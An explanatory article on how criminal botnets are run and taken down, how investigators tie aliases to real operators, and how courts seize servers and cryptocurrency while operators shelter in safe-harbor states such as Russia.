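# Human botnet operators and the states that shelter them

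## How botnets are run and what a takedown does

A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software (malware) and controlled as a group, usually without their owners' knowledge. The person who controls it is its operator. Some operators steal from the owners of the infected computers, some use the computers to attack third parties, and many rent or sell their access to other criminals. Botnets vary widely in size. Sality, running since 2003, had a little over 15,000 machines when investigators disrupted it in August 2026. Four other botnets had together taken over more than three million devices by March 2026, according to Hackread's *Global Police Strike Dismantles Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid, and Mossad Botnet Networks*.

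The usual response to a botnet is a takedown, in which police, courts or companies coordinate to cut the operators off from it. People use the word loosely, but cutting operators off is different from catching them or removing the malware from the infected computers.

### How a computer joins a botnet

Botnet operators have traditionally infected computers through email. Qakbot, a botnet that the FBI took over in 2023, spread mainly through spam messages with malicious attachments or links, according to an FBI agent's warrant application to a court in Los Angeles (US Department of Justice, 2023). The criminals behind another piece of malware, Gootloader, used search engines instead. They broke into websites built with the WordPress publishing software and pushed their own pages up the search results, where they used a fake legal document as bait, according to the Dutch police's *Internationale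 actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026).

Some botnets spread without anyone clicking on anything. The operators of Mirai, a botnet of internet-connected gadgets, scanned the whole internet for devices with a default password or an unrepaired flaw, as Collier, Clayton and colleagues explain in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*. Operators also have to keep recruiting machines, because a botnet shrinks as owners clean or replace theirs. To do this, they have to write or buy a new version of the malware that antivirus software misses, and send it out again.

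### How orders reach the machines

A command-and-control server sends instructions to the infected machines and collects data from them. If a botnet had only one such server and the machines contacted it directly, anyone who examined an infected machine could find the server's address, and police could seize the server. Operators therefore put layers between the server and the infected machines.

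Qakbot's control network had three tiers. The malware on each victim's computer carried a list of roughly 10 to 20 "Tier 1" addresses and tried them one after another, every one to four minutes. The Tier 1 machines were themselves victims' computers that the operators had loaded with an extra relay module. They forwarded encrypted messages to the operators' rented Tier 2 servers, which passed them to a Tier 3 server that controlled the whole botnet. Orders travelled back by the same route. The set of relays kept changing. In June 2023, US agencies counted 853 of them in 63 countries, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA-FBI advisory covers identification, disruption of QakBot infrastructure; provides mitigation action*. Someone examining one infected computer would therefore have found the addresses of other victims but nothing about the operators.

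Other operators do without a central server. In a peer-to-peer botnet such as Sality, infected machines pass orders directly to one another, so there is no single computer to seize. Some operators keep backup channels for sending orders. Glassworm, a botnet that stole software developers' login details, could receive orders through a blockchain, the BitTorrent file-sharing network, Google Calendar or rented servers. In May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation (a nonprofit that tracks infected machines) cut all four at once, according to TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026). If they had left one open, the operators could presumably have used it to restore the rest.

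### How access becomes money

Fraud is the most direct way to make money from a botnet. For example, the malware steals banking passwords, and someone uses them to log in and transfer the money.

Renting out the botnet spares the operator that trouble. Customers of a "booter" service pay to flood a target with traffic until it goes offline, often just to knock an opponent out of an online game. Customers of a pay-per-install service pay to have their own malware put on machines someone else has already infected. SmokeLoader was a pay-per-install service run by someone known as "Superstar", according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*.

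Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. The criminals often steal copies first and threaten to publish them. Ransomware groups can buy access to company networks from the operator of a loader, which is malware that installs other malware on a machine. Qakbot was a loader. This access can be expensive. After one company paid a ransom of about $100,000 in 2021, about $48,000 went to an address that a Qakbot administrator had supplied.

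The ransomware group then divides its own takings between its core team and its affiliates, so a single ransom can provide income for three separate businesses. The core team writes and maintains the ransomware. Affiliates, criminals who use another group's malware for a share of the proceeds, break into victims' systems and usually negotiate the ransom. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, studied Conti, one of the largest such groups, using about 168,000 chat messages leaked by a Ukrainian researcher. At 17 of 32 Conti ransom addresses, the money was immediately split between two wallets. The core team kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%, and the affiliate got the rest.

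### Who does the work

*The GozNym criminal network*, a US Department of Justice chart, lists the members of one bank-fraud gang by job and city. A developer from Orenburg in Russia created the malware with other coders and leased it to the gang's leader in Tbilisi, Georgia. The leader recruited the others on Russian-speaking criminal forums. "Crypters", one of them in Moldova, hid the malware from antivirus programs, and spammers sent it out. An administrator in Poltava, Ukraine, ran the hosting. Specialists in Bulgaria and Ukraine broke into the victims' bank accounts and transferred money out. Money launderers in Russia and Ukraine supplied accounts to receive the stolen money, and "mules" withdrew some of it as cash.

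Which of these people could such a business not replace? The evidence is indirect, and some of it cuts against intuition.

Programmers seem fairly easy to replace. One Conti manager reported a staff of about 80 with a monthly payroll of roughly $146,000. Conti recruited through ordinary Russian job sites, and some recruits did not know what their employer did. Even the original author of malware can become dispensable. After the source code of Zeus, another bank-fraud program, leaked, other criminals started charging a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it.

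Gray and colleagues concluded that Conti's most important members were the managers, who oversaw the work, paid salaries and approved expenses. That is plausible, but they identified key members partly by counting who exchanged messages with whom. Anyone who runs a payroll will score high on that measure, even if someone else could do the job.

There is better evidence about the people who keep the servers running. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booter services and found that they spent most of their time on tedious upkeep: renting servers, dodging bans by hosting companies, and moving when someone shut them down. Few competent people will do this work, and when one of them quits, the service can quickly lose its reputation and its customers. The study rests on eleven interviews. Booters are also small businesses next to Conti, which could afford to pay people to do tedious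 work, so the shortage may be less acute among larger operations.

*Bulletproof Defense* (NCSC New Zealand, 2025) defines a bulletproof hosting provider as one that knowingly leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. Many gangs can depend on one provider. CyberBunker, a German host, housed command-and-control servers for several botnets (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, *CyberBunker 2.0*, 2021). But these providers increasingly resell capacity from legitimate data centres, which may not know who the end customer is, and that capacity is easier to replace.

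Affiliates and mules are probably the easiest to do without. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Rustam Rafailevich Gallyamov* (2025) lists eight ransomware groups that got access through Qakbot's alleged leader, so losing any one customer would hardly have put him out of business. Unlike the others, the operator holds the encryption keys, the customers' trust and usually the money.

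### The steps of a takedown

A full operation runs roughly in this order.

1. Map the network. Investigators trace how orders travel, from the infected machines up through the relays to whatever is in control, and look for backup channels.
2. Identify the people behind the online aliases.
3. Obtain court orders. For Qakbot, US agents applied for separate warrants covering the program that would disconnect victims' computers and the servers on American soil; the US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Resources* collects the papers. Companies can go to court as well. Microsoft and its partners used civil orders against StealC, a password-stealing program, according to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*.
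4. Seize the servers and the domains (the internet names through which machines find them). In November 2026 police in nine countries took 235 servers and 257 domains from the networks behind three malware kits, as Otto (2026) reports in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*.
5. Redirect or clean the infected machines. Defenders can point the machines to a sinkhole, a server of their own, so that they no longer reach the operators. This leaves the malware in place. Removing it means changing software on computers that belong to the victims, which is why the FBI asked a judge first.
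6. Arrest the suspects and, if they are abroad, seek extradition, the formal handing over of a suspect by one state to another for trial.
7. Follow the money. Two days after the Qakbot warrant for victims' computers, an FBI agent applied to seize the contents of 20 cryptocurrency wallets, in the US Department of Justice's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023).
8. Check the result. After police seized dozens of booter domains in 2022 and 2023, they put up notices on the dead sites, and the researchers behind *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) used the traffic to those notices to see where the customers went next.

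In practice, operations return to earlier steps. Police found SmokeLoader's customers in a database they had seized in an earlier round, so step four supplied the names for step two. Operations also skip steps, and police have the least control over arrest because it depends on the state where the suspect lives.

A safe-harbor state is one that neither hands over operators who attack foreigners nor reliably prosecutes them itself. Russia is the usual example. Six countries, including the United States, Georgia and Ukraine, worked together against GozNym, but five Russian men, including the developer, still got away, according to ITPro's *Police hunt the 'GozNym' malware gang*. Operators in such a state have a good chance of avoiding arrest, but no guarantee. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) records that officers arrested operators of the Dyre bank-fraud botnet in Moscow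 in November 2015.

### Stopping the botnet, stopping the people, reducing the harm

Takedown announcements tend not to distinguish between three aims: disabling the botnet, so that its operator can no longer command the machines; stopping the people behind it, so that they don't build another; and reducing the harm to victims, who may still have malware on their computers or stolen passwords for sale. An operation can achieve any one of these without achieving the others.

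Each machine in the Sality botnet kept a list of well-connected peers and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online, but it could not tell a real peer from an impostor. On August 31, 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners used that weakness to replace the real peers on those lists with sinkholes, as the company describes in *Peer Pressure* (2026). The operator could no longer send the machines anything. Police in the United States and Europe also acted against related domains, but the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced no arrest. The suspected operators are Russian, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

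The takedown only partly helped the victims. Shadowserver began working with internet providers to warn them, and the botnet could no longer deliver new malware. But whatever Sality had already installed stayed active. For eight years that had mainly been a program that monitored the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the operator's own, so victims who ignored the warning could presumably still have their payments diverted to the operator.

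Arresting Sality's operator would not by itself have stopped the malware from spreading, because it attached itself to program files automatically.

Still, there is a strong argument that the people matter most. Ife and colleagues say the fundamental problem with takedowns is that operators who aren't prosecuted may revive the botnet and make it harder to take down. Dyre's history is consistent with this. After the 2015 takedown, its remaining members moved to a new botnet, Trickbot, which later supplied infections for Conti. If this is what usually happens, seizing servers does little more than delay the operators and protect victims until the botnet is rebuilt.

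The central question about takedowns is how much stopping the people affects whether the botnet stays down and whether victims suffer less. The answer also matters for a botnet run by an AI system with no person behind it, because police would have nobody to arrest. Even with human operators, success may not depend entirely on arrests. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, published by Cambridge researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that people leave cybercrime far more often through burnout than through the courts. If so, a takedown that makes an operator's job more tedious might drive some people out without an arrest, though someone with Conti's income has more reason to put up with the tedium than someone running a booter.

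## Finding out who runs a botnet

Botnet operators deal with customers and partners under aliases, so the police usually start with an alias. They then have to show that whoever used the alias ran the botnet, and that a particular person used the alias. Most evidence helps with only one of these. For example, a server's logs may record everything an administrator did but contain no clue to the administrator's name.

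### From a server to a house in Ottawa

KimWolf, one of the four botnets whose servers US agents seized in March 2026, flooded its targets with traffic. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, Peterson (2026) told a court in Alaska why he believed that "Dort", one of its main administrators, was a Canadian named Jacob Butler. Butler had told a journalist that he was not involved, and a complaint is only an accusation.

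The investigation began with a tip from an employee of Lumen, a US hosting company, who noticed KimWolf servers communicating with a machine that Lumen rented out. Peterson, a US Defense Department investigator, got a warrant for the machine's records and found that it was the botnet's command-and-control server. Its logs listed thousands of attacks, and several victims confirmed the dates and times. The logs also listed the internet addresses from which someone had logged in with full control. Whoever set up the server had downloaded its software from a site where one member's profile had the name "Dort".

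Some of those logins came through a VPN, a service that hides a user's internet address behind one of its own. But two of the VPN addresses also appeared in the login records of two accounts on the chat platform Discord, where the user discussed developing the botnet and claimed to have named its malware. On three days in September 2025, someone logged in to both accounts without the VPN, from an address that Bell Canada had assigned to Butler's home. Another Bell address linked the Discord accounts to a Google account in Butler's name. Browser cookies showed that the same device had also opened a Google account called "dortdev133".

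No single link here would be enough. Many customers can share a VPN address, so one match between the server and a Discord account could be a coincidence. Two matches over the same months make that less likely. A home IP address identifies a household, but someone else in the house may have been at the keyboard. Internet providers also reassign IP addresses, sometimes within days, so investigators need the provider's records for the exact date. The search of Butler's home helped show who was at the keyboard. Canadian police told Peterson they had found videos in which Butler recorded himself launching attacks.

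### Slips, payments and informers

Running a botnet for years gives its operators many chances to make mistakes. Peterson (2022), in *Criminal Complaint*, reports that members of the group behind DanaBot, a program that steals passwords, infected their own computers with it, sometimes to test it and sometimes by accident. The malware then copied their private data to the group's servers, and the FBI obtained copies of those servers. Such data can help identify operators, but security researchers also infect machines on purpose, so a computer's presence in the data doesn't prove that its owner is an operator. For one suspect, Peterson also relied on forum advertisements and on searches of the man's online accounts, which contained identifying photographs and documents.

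Reused aliases are another common slip. In 2009 and 2010 the FBI searched a server in Brooklyn where a bank-fraud gang had recorded all its chats. In one, a member called "aqua" asked a partner to send a phone number to an email address beginning with "aquamo". According to *Criminal Complaint* (Foiles, 2019), Russian police examined the email account at the Americans' request and found messages addressed both to "aqua" and to Maksim Yakubets. Its user had booked travel in Yakubets's name and arranged the delivery of a baby carriage. Yakubets went on to lead Evil Corp, a Moscow gang that ran the Dridex bank-fraud botnet.

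An alias doesn't reliably identify one person, though, because two people can choose the same one, and an operator can sell an account or hand it to a partner.

Cryptocurrency payments are public, so investigators can often trace a ransom from the victim to a wallet. To identify the wallet's owner, they need other evidence, such as an exchange's customer records or a device that holds the wallet's keys. The Qakbot payment of 2021, for example, led only to an administrator's alias. Ordinary bank accounts have names on them, but the names can point to the wrong people. The gang in the "aqua" case sent stolen money to the accounts of Americans who had been looking for work online. One of them said she had been hired as the US representative of a Russian software company.

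Informers can link an alias to a person directly, because they may know who uses it. One told Peterson that he or she had worked with Butler on KimWolf and that Butler was "Dort". Peterson warned the court that this person feared prosecution and might be biased, but gave the account some weight because the informer knew details that were not public. Knowing those details shows that the informer was close to the botnet, but not that the informer was honest about who ran it, since a guilty insider would also know them and have a reason to blame someone else. A second man, whom Peterson suspected of helping to develop KimWolf, also told Canadian police that Butler was "Dort".

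### What leaked chats can prove

Leaked chats are good evidence of what each alias did, because the participants didn't expect outsiders to read them. The biggest leaks came in 2022, from Conti and from the group behind the Trickbot botnet. The Trickbot files held about 250,000 messages and 500 possible cryptocurrency wallet addresses, according to Intel 471's *More Alleged Trickbot and Conti Gang Members Sanctioned, Charged* (2023). BleepingComputer reports that members asked someone called "Stern" for approval before carrying out attacks or hiring lawyers for arrested colleagues, which is strong evidence that "Stern" was in charge.

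The leaks are weaker evidence of who "Stern" was. Along with the chats, the leakers of the Trickbot files published what they said were members' real names, but the leakers were anonymous, so each name is a claim by an unknown person. Leakers also have motives and can omit or alter material.

Investigators can check chats against other records. In 2009 a member of "aqua"'s gang sent him a list of people who had received money stolen from the Franciscan Sisters of Chicago. Foiles found that the list matched the actual recipients and amounts.

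### Which alias was Vitaly Kovalev's?

US prosecutors knew Kovalev's name years before Trickbot appeared in 2016. In February 2012 a grand jury in New Jersey indicted him over bank fraud in 2009 and 2010 that moved nearly $1 million out of victims' accounts, according to the U.S. Secret Service's *Vitaly Nikolayevich Kovalev*. The indictment stayed secret, and it remained publicly unclear which Trickbot alias, if any, belonged to him.

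The United States and Britain gave the first official answer in February 2023, when they sanctioned him. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *United States and United Kingdom Sanction Members of Russia-Based Trickbot Cybercrime Gang* (2023) called him a "senior figure" known as "Bentley" and "Ben", but did not mention "Stern".

Seven months later the US government sanctioned another Russian, Maksim Galochkin, and its Federal Register listing gave "Bentley" as his alias too. At least some public evidence supports the identification of Galochkin. The listing includes four email addresses built on another of his aliases, and Intel 471 found nothing in its own data to contradict the identification.

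In May 2025 Germany's federal police, the BKA, named Kovalev as the founder and leader of Trickbot, known by the aliases "Stern" and "Ben". The BKA had analysed names and chats that had been circulating since 2022, according to heise online's *BKA names identity of the suspected boss of the Trickbot gang*. An anonymous leaker called "GangExposed" had named him about a month earlier, according to SecurityWeek's *Alleged Conti, TrickBot Gang Leader Unmasked*. The two identifications would confirm each other only if they were based on different evidence, and both may come from the same leaked files.

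There is good public evidence of what "Stern" did. *Evil Corp* (2024), by Britain's National Crime Agency, also supports Kovalev's long involvement with this circle, dating his work with Yakubets to at least 2009. The evidence that Kovalev is "Stern" is weaker, since neither heise online nor BleepingComputer reports which record connects them. The BKA may well have such a record, but outsiders currently have to trust its identification.

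### Enough for intelligence, sanctions or a trial

How sure the authorities need to be depends on what they want to do with the name. For example, they have made different claims for different purposes about Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, Yakubets's second in command at Evil Corp.

For intelligence, a well-founded suspicion can be enough, since the aim is to decide whom to watch. In 2022 the security company Mandiant reported that a group linked to Evil Corp was possibly an affiliate of LockBit, a large ransomware operation. According to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*, LockBit's administrator denied it. He had a reason to deny it, because US sanctions had made it effectively illegal for American companies to pay Evil Corp.

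In February 2024 police seized LockBit's systems. After months of work on the data, the National Crime Agency concluded that an affiliate called "Beverley" was Ryzhenkov, according to Computer Weekly's *Unmasked*. "Beverley" had generated more than 60 copies of the ransomware and tried to extort at least $100 million, though not every copy was necessarily used in an attack and the sum is what was demanded, not what victims paid. Records that LockBit kept for its own use are better evidence than its administrator's public denials, but they only describe what an account did. The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) credits the identification to LockBit's data without explaining how investigators linked the account to Ryzhenkov.

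Officials can sanction someone once they decide that the person meets the legal criteria, and no court has to approve the decision first. In Kovalev's case, the US Treasury cited an order covering people who "materially assisted" malicious cyber activity, described his role in a few words and published no evidence. It sanctioned seven men that day, and only Kovalev was known to face criminal charges, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Britain, the United States and Australia all sanctioned Ryzhenkov in October 2024.

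To charge someone with a crime in the United States, prosecutors need probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed it. To win a conviction, they must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, with evidence that the court will admit and the defence can challenge.

Foiles explains in a footnote that Russian officials answered the American request about "aqua" with sworn summaries and kept the underlying records. He thought the summaries were reliable, but US prosecutors could not force the Russian officials to testify, so he gathered further evidence that a trial court would accept.

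The US charges against Ryzhenkov concern BitPaymer, an older kind of ransomware, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Series of Ransomware Attacks*. They date from March 2023, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports, about eleven months before police seized LockBit's systems, so the indictment can't have depended on data from those systems. Convicting him of the BitPaymer attacks would also not prove that he was "Beverley".

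Police do not obtain arrest warrants for every suspect they identify. In Operation Endgame 2.0, the action in which the BKA named Kovalev, investigators identified 37 suspects and obtained 20 international arrest warrants, according to heise online's *Operation Endgame 2.0*.

Prosecutors can also bring charges before they know a suspect's name. In its case against the "aqua" gang, the U.S. Department of Justice (2012) charged several named men and three "John Does" known only by their aliases, including "aqua" as John Doe #2. This let prosecutors proceed against the people they had identified without waiting to identify the rest.

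### Keeping charges secret or publishing them

A court can seal charges, keeping them secret so that the suspect continues to travel. French authorities had a suspected LockBit developer arrested while he was on holiday outside Russia. US prosecutors filed a sealed complaint against Pyotr Levashov, who ran the Kelihos botnet, in March 2017. They announced his indictment in April, when he was already facing extradition (emptywheel, *Turns Out Alaska Won't Get to See Russian Hacker Pyotr Levashov*, 2017).

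Once charges are public, the suspect knows to stay at home, but the police can ask the public for help. When US prosecutors unsealed the charges against Yakubets in December 2019, about three weeks after the Foiles complaint, they offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged with Decade-Long Series of Hacking and Bank Fraud Offenses*.

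Other suspects' charges stayed sealed for much longer. Ryzhenkov's were sealed for about a year and a half, and Kovalev's for eleven years. The DanaBot complaint was sealed for more than three years, until prosecutors unsealed it in May 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2025). In all these cases, prosecutors went public when governments were announcing sanctions or police were seizing servers. A government can't sanction someone in secret, and an operator who loses his servers knows he is being pursued, so keeping the charges sealed is much less useful by then.

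Sealing charges also achieves little if the suspect never leaves a safe-harbor state. All 20 people under warrant after Endgame 2.0 were in Russia, the BKA's president, Holger Münch, said in heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*. But prosecutors can't know in advance who will travel. The charges against Kovalev stayed sealed for eleven years without leading to an arrest, and in that time he allegedly built Trickbot. No one knows whether publishing them in 2012 would have hindered him.

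### What a name allows, and how errors show

Knowing a suspect's name is useful even without an arrest. Banks can check their customers against a sanctions list of names, which they could hardly do with aliases. Prosecutors can try to take a suspect's money, as when they moved to forfeit more than $24 million seized from Rustam Gallyamov, Qakbot's alleged leader, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme*. Investigators can also follow someone from one gang to another, as they did with Ryzhenkov. Münch said the BKA names suspects partly to ruin their reputation among other criminals.

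A trial is the best test of an identification because the defence can challenge the evidence. Suspects who stay in Russia rarely face trial abroad, so mistakes in identifying them have to be found in other ways. One warning sign is an alias attached to two people. The US government's published listings link "Bentley" to both Kovalev and Galochkin, but don't show whether both men used it, perhaps at different times, or one of the listings is wrong.

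In 2019, Foiles still referred to one member of the "aqua" gang only as "mricq", seven years after prosecutors had charged him as John Doe #3.

If a botnet keeps running after police act against its supposed leader, that is weak evidence that they have the wrong person. Security experts told Peterson that KimWolf was running again after the March 2026 seizures. He attributed this to Butler, partly because of boastful messages from "Dort", but he also believed that a team ran the botnet, so a partner could have restored it.

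Someone the US Treasury has sanctioned by mistake can apply to have their name removed, but they may have to do so without seeing the evidence against them.

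## Seizing a botnet while its operators stay free

Courts can let police take a botnet's servers, redirect the infected machines and seize the operator's money while he is in another country, sometimes before anyone knows his name. Qakbot and the password-stealing program StealC both lost their servers this way, but reappeared within months.

### Servers and domains

To get a US warrant for a server, investigators have to show a judge probable cause to believe that it holds evidence of a crime or that criminals are using it to commit one, but they don't have to show who rents it. Seizing the whole botnet is harder, because its servers are usually in several countries and a judge's order normally covers only those in the judge's own. If police in one country act before the others, the operator can move everything to the remaining servers.

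The seizures therefore have to happen at the same time. Authorities in seven countries, including Romania and Latvia, acted against Qakbot in August 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Operation Endgame, the international campaign against botnets and related malware that began in May 2024, needed even more preparation. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work across borders, organised five coordination meetings for the first round and ran a centre to manage the simultaneous raids (*Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems*, Eurojust, 2024).

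Seizing a server achieves little if the malware finds it through a domain, because the operator can point the domain to a new server and the infected machines will connect to that one instead. Police therefore also ask courts to order the company that manages the domain to give them control of it, so that they can point it to a sinkhole or a seizure notice. This works only if the company is in a country whose courts cooperate.

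The mix of servers and domains that police seize depends on how the criminals work. In November 2026 police seized 218 domains but only 14 servers from the network behind Gootloader, malware spread through fake legal documents, according to Operation Endgame's *6.4 million victim datasets secured in international operation against malware networks*. Gootloader's operators used websites they had hacked, which probably explains why they needed so few servers of their own.

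### Cleaning computers that belong to victims

On August 21, 2023, a judge in Los Angeles signed the warrant that let the FBI remove Qakbot from victims' computers. Since 2016, US court rules have let one judge approve remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, so the FBI did not need a warrant from every district with a victim.

Four days later, investigators gained access to the botnet and redirected its traffic through their own servers. They then instructed the infected computers to download a file that uninstalled Qakbot, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*. Investigators could do this because the operators had designed Qakbot to accept new files through its control network. The department also published the uninstaller's hash, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone who finds the file on a computer identify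 it.

The uninstaller removed only Qakbot, not the malware Qakbot's customers had already installed. A program that tried to remove every kind of malware would have been more likely to damage victims' computers and harder to justify to a judge.

The Justice Department announced that Qakbot had infected more than 700,000 computers, but the FBI probably cleaned far fewer. SC Media's *Qakbot botnet brought down in major global operation led by US* reported that the operation had uninstalled the malware from all the infected computers, while Krebs on Security (2023) wrote of tens of thousands. The lower figure is more plausible because investigators could reach a computer only if it was switched on and still infected.

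With a court's permission, US authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers that were spreading it, including some that hosted hacked WordPress sites, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Operation Endgame counted 681 cleaned websites, and both figures can be correct because one server can host many sites. Cleaning a website protects its future visitors but doesn't fix computers that are already infected. Shadowserver worked with internet providers to find and help the owners of those computers.

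The number of machines cleaned is a poor measure of how much harm an operation prevents. Gootloader infected at least 25,000 computers worldwide from 2018 on, and its operators sold ransomware gangs access to them. The Justice Department linked it to attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million, or roughly $650,000 each. Most of the other infections may have caused little loss, so an operation that protected a few large companies could prevent more harm than one that cleaned thousands of home computers.

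Investigators can also warn people whose passwords the criminals have stolen, but someone still has to read the warning and change the passwords. The FBI gave credentials stolen through Qakbot to Have I Been Pwned, a free website where people can check whether their details have leaked. Shadowserver sent records of past infections to 201 national computer security teams.

### Suing people nobody has identified

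Microsoft's civil suit in Miami over StealC and a loader called Amadey was against "John Does 1-5." The company published notice of the suit on June 24, 2026. The court let Microsoft serve the unknown defendants electronically, partly by posting the papers on a website, and they had 21 days to answer, according to Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026). A US court can rule by default against defendants who don't answer, and botnet operators have good reason not to, since they would have to identify themselves.

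Microsoft is unlikely to collect damages from such people. The suit is useful because a judge can give orders to law-abiding companies whose services the criminals use. In another Microsoft case, against four unknown defendants, the judge ordered a domain registrar to bar access to a domain, according to Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation*. Microsoft alleged that two of the four had set up more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to obtain certificates that make Windows treat software as trusted, and had sold the certificates to other criminals.

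The Miami suit used the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a US law against organised crime that lets a plaintiff treat several people as members of one criminal enterprise. Microsoft had used the law before, but this time used it to link two kinds of malware with different developers. Microsoft argues in *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) that Amadey and StealC relied on the same infrastructure, and that criminals find it harder to recover when they lose several parts of an operation at once.

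There is a good practical case for seizing a botnet while its operators stay free. Amadey got into computers and StealC stole the passwords, and Microsoft linked the pair to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026, according to Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*. The legal case is less certain. Two gangs can rent from the same bulletproof host without knowing each other, so shared servers alone are weak evidence of a shared enterprise. Microsoft may have stronger evidence, but nobody in court has a reason to challenge it if no defendant appears.

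### Taking the money

One way US prosecutors can take criminal proceeds is criminal forfeiture, which is part of a sentence and so requires a conviction. The indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, Qakbot's alleged leader, includes a forfeiture claim. If convicted, he would have to give up his proceeds from the crimes or, if the government can't find them, other property of the same value. Prosecutors can't collect on this claim while he stays in Russia.

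Civil forfeiture is a suit against the property itself. The government has to show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime, but doesn't need to convict anyone. An owner can contest the claim, but US law lets a judge refuse to hear an owner who is staying abroad to avoid criminal charges. This makes civil forfeiture effective against people in safe-harbor states, but it also means a judge may award the government millions of dollars without hearing the owner's case.

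A court order cannot move cryptocurrency by itself, so to take control of it, investigators need the wallet's keys or the help of a company that holds the funds. Without either, they can still make the money harder to spend. The headline of Operation Endgame's June 2026 release said that police had seized more than €41 million in cryptocurrency, but the text below it said they had "identified, flagged, and thereby restricted" the money. An exchange that sees the flag can refuse the coins, but the criminals may still hold them, and the coins cannot be used to repay victims.

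Police have seized much less than the criminals earned. In May 2024 Eurojust reported that one main suspect had made at least €69 million by renting out infrastructure for ransomware attacks. Investigators were watching his transactions and already had permission to seize the money when they could. A year later, police had seized a total of €21.2 million from all suspects in Operation Endgame.

### Qakbot after August 2023

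When the FBI and its partners took over Qakbot, they also seized more than 170 bitcoin and more than $4 million in USDT and USDC, two cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar. Together these were worth about $8.6 million at the time. The operators remained free, but they had lost their servers, control of the infected machines and some of their savings.

In December 2023, less than four months after the takedown, Microsoft reported a small new campaign of Qakbot emails aimed at the hospitality industry. In May 2025 Qakbot was again among the targets of Operation Endgame, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025).

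US prosecutors allege that Gallyamov and his partners had by then found a way to work without a botnet. They picked a company, identified its administrators and technical staff, and signed those employees up for so many email subscriptions that their inboxes became unusable. Then they contacted the employees, posing as technicians there to fix the problem, and tricked them into running malicious code or otherwise giving access. The gang sold or gave this access to ransomware groups, as it had done with access from Qakbot.

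This "spam bomb" method uses persuasion instead of a botnet. It is probably slower, because someone has to research each company and talk to its staff. But it leaves police with much less to seize, and an uninstaller is no use against it.

A grand jury in Los Angeles indicted Gallyamov on May 2, 2025, and prosecutors unsealed the charges on May 22. He faces one count each of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, with a maximum of 25 years in prison if convicted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*. No court has tested the allegations. The department said he was not in custody and was believed to be in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. He appears not to have been arrested as of early December 2026.

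On the day they unsealed the charges, prosecutors also sued to forfeit more than $24 million in cryptocurrency, including more than 30 bitcoin and $700,000 in USDT that the FBI had seized from Gallyamov on April 25, 2025. These new seizures added about $4 million to the earlier $8.6 million. The rest of the increase came mainly from the price of bitcoin, which had roughly quadrupled since August 2023.

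The government says it wants to return the money to victims. On its page for them, it asks whether they paid a ransom and, if so, to what address, how much and when, because a claim depends on linking a payment to the seized funds. The page mentions no ruling on the forfeiture.

### What eight payments can show

The US Department of Justice's indictment lists eight bitcoin payments that Gallyamov allegedly received after ransomware attacks. It doesn't include dollar values, so those below are estimates from bitcoin's approximate closing price on the day of each payment.

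| Date | Victim | Ransomware | Bitcoin | Approximate value that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 4, 2021 | Nebraska technology company | Conti | 15.25 | $750,000 |
| December 16, 2021 | Wisconsin manufacturer | Conti | 5.07 | $240,000 |
| January 25, 2022 | Canadian real estate company | Conti | 2.28 | $84,000 |
| May 12, 2022 | Wisconsin marketing company | Black Basta | 4.00 | $116,000 |
| December 20, 2022 | Tennessee music company | Black Basta | 19.15 | $324,000 |
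| March 20, 2023 | Colorado communications company | Black Basta | 17.98 | $500,000 |
| January 17, 2025 | Pennsylvania technology company | Black Basta | 19.81 | $2.1 million |
| January 24, 2025 | Maryland insurance company | Cactus | 9.42 | $990,000 |

The payments total about 93 bitcoin, worth about $5.1 million when they arrived. About 29 of those bitcoin, making up about 60% of the dollar value, came in January 2025, 17 months after the takedown. If the allegations are true, Gallyamov received more in dollars in one week of that month than in all six listed payments from before the takedown.

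The indictment describes each of the first seven payments as Gallyamov's share of a ransom. It describes the last, from the Maryland company, as a ransom payment that he received, so he may have had to pass some of it on. Even without that payment, the one from the Pennsylvania company was worth about as much as the first six together.

The list also suggests that Gallyamov kept a major customer, the ransomware group Black Basta, after he lost his botnet in the takedown. Black Basta accounts for three payments before August 2023 and one after.

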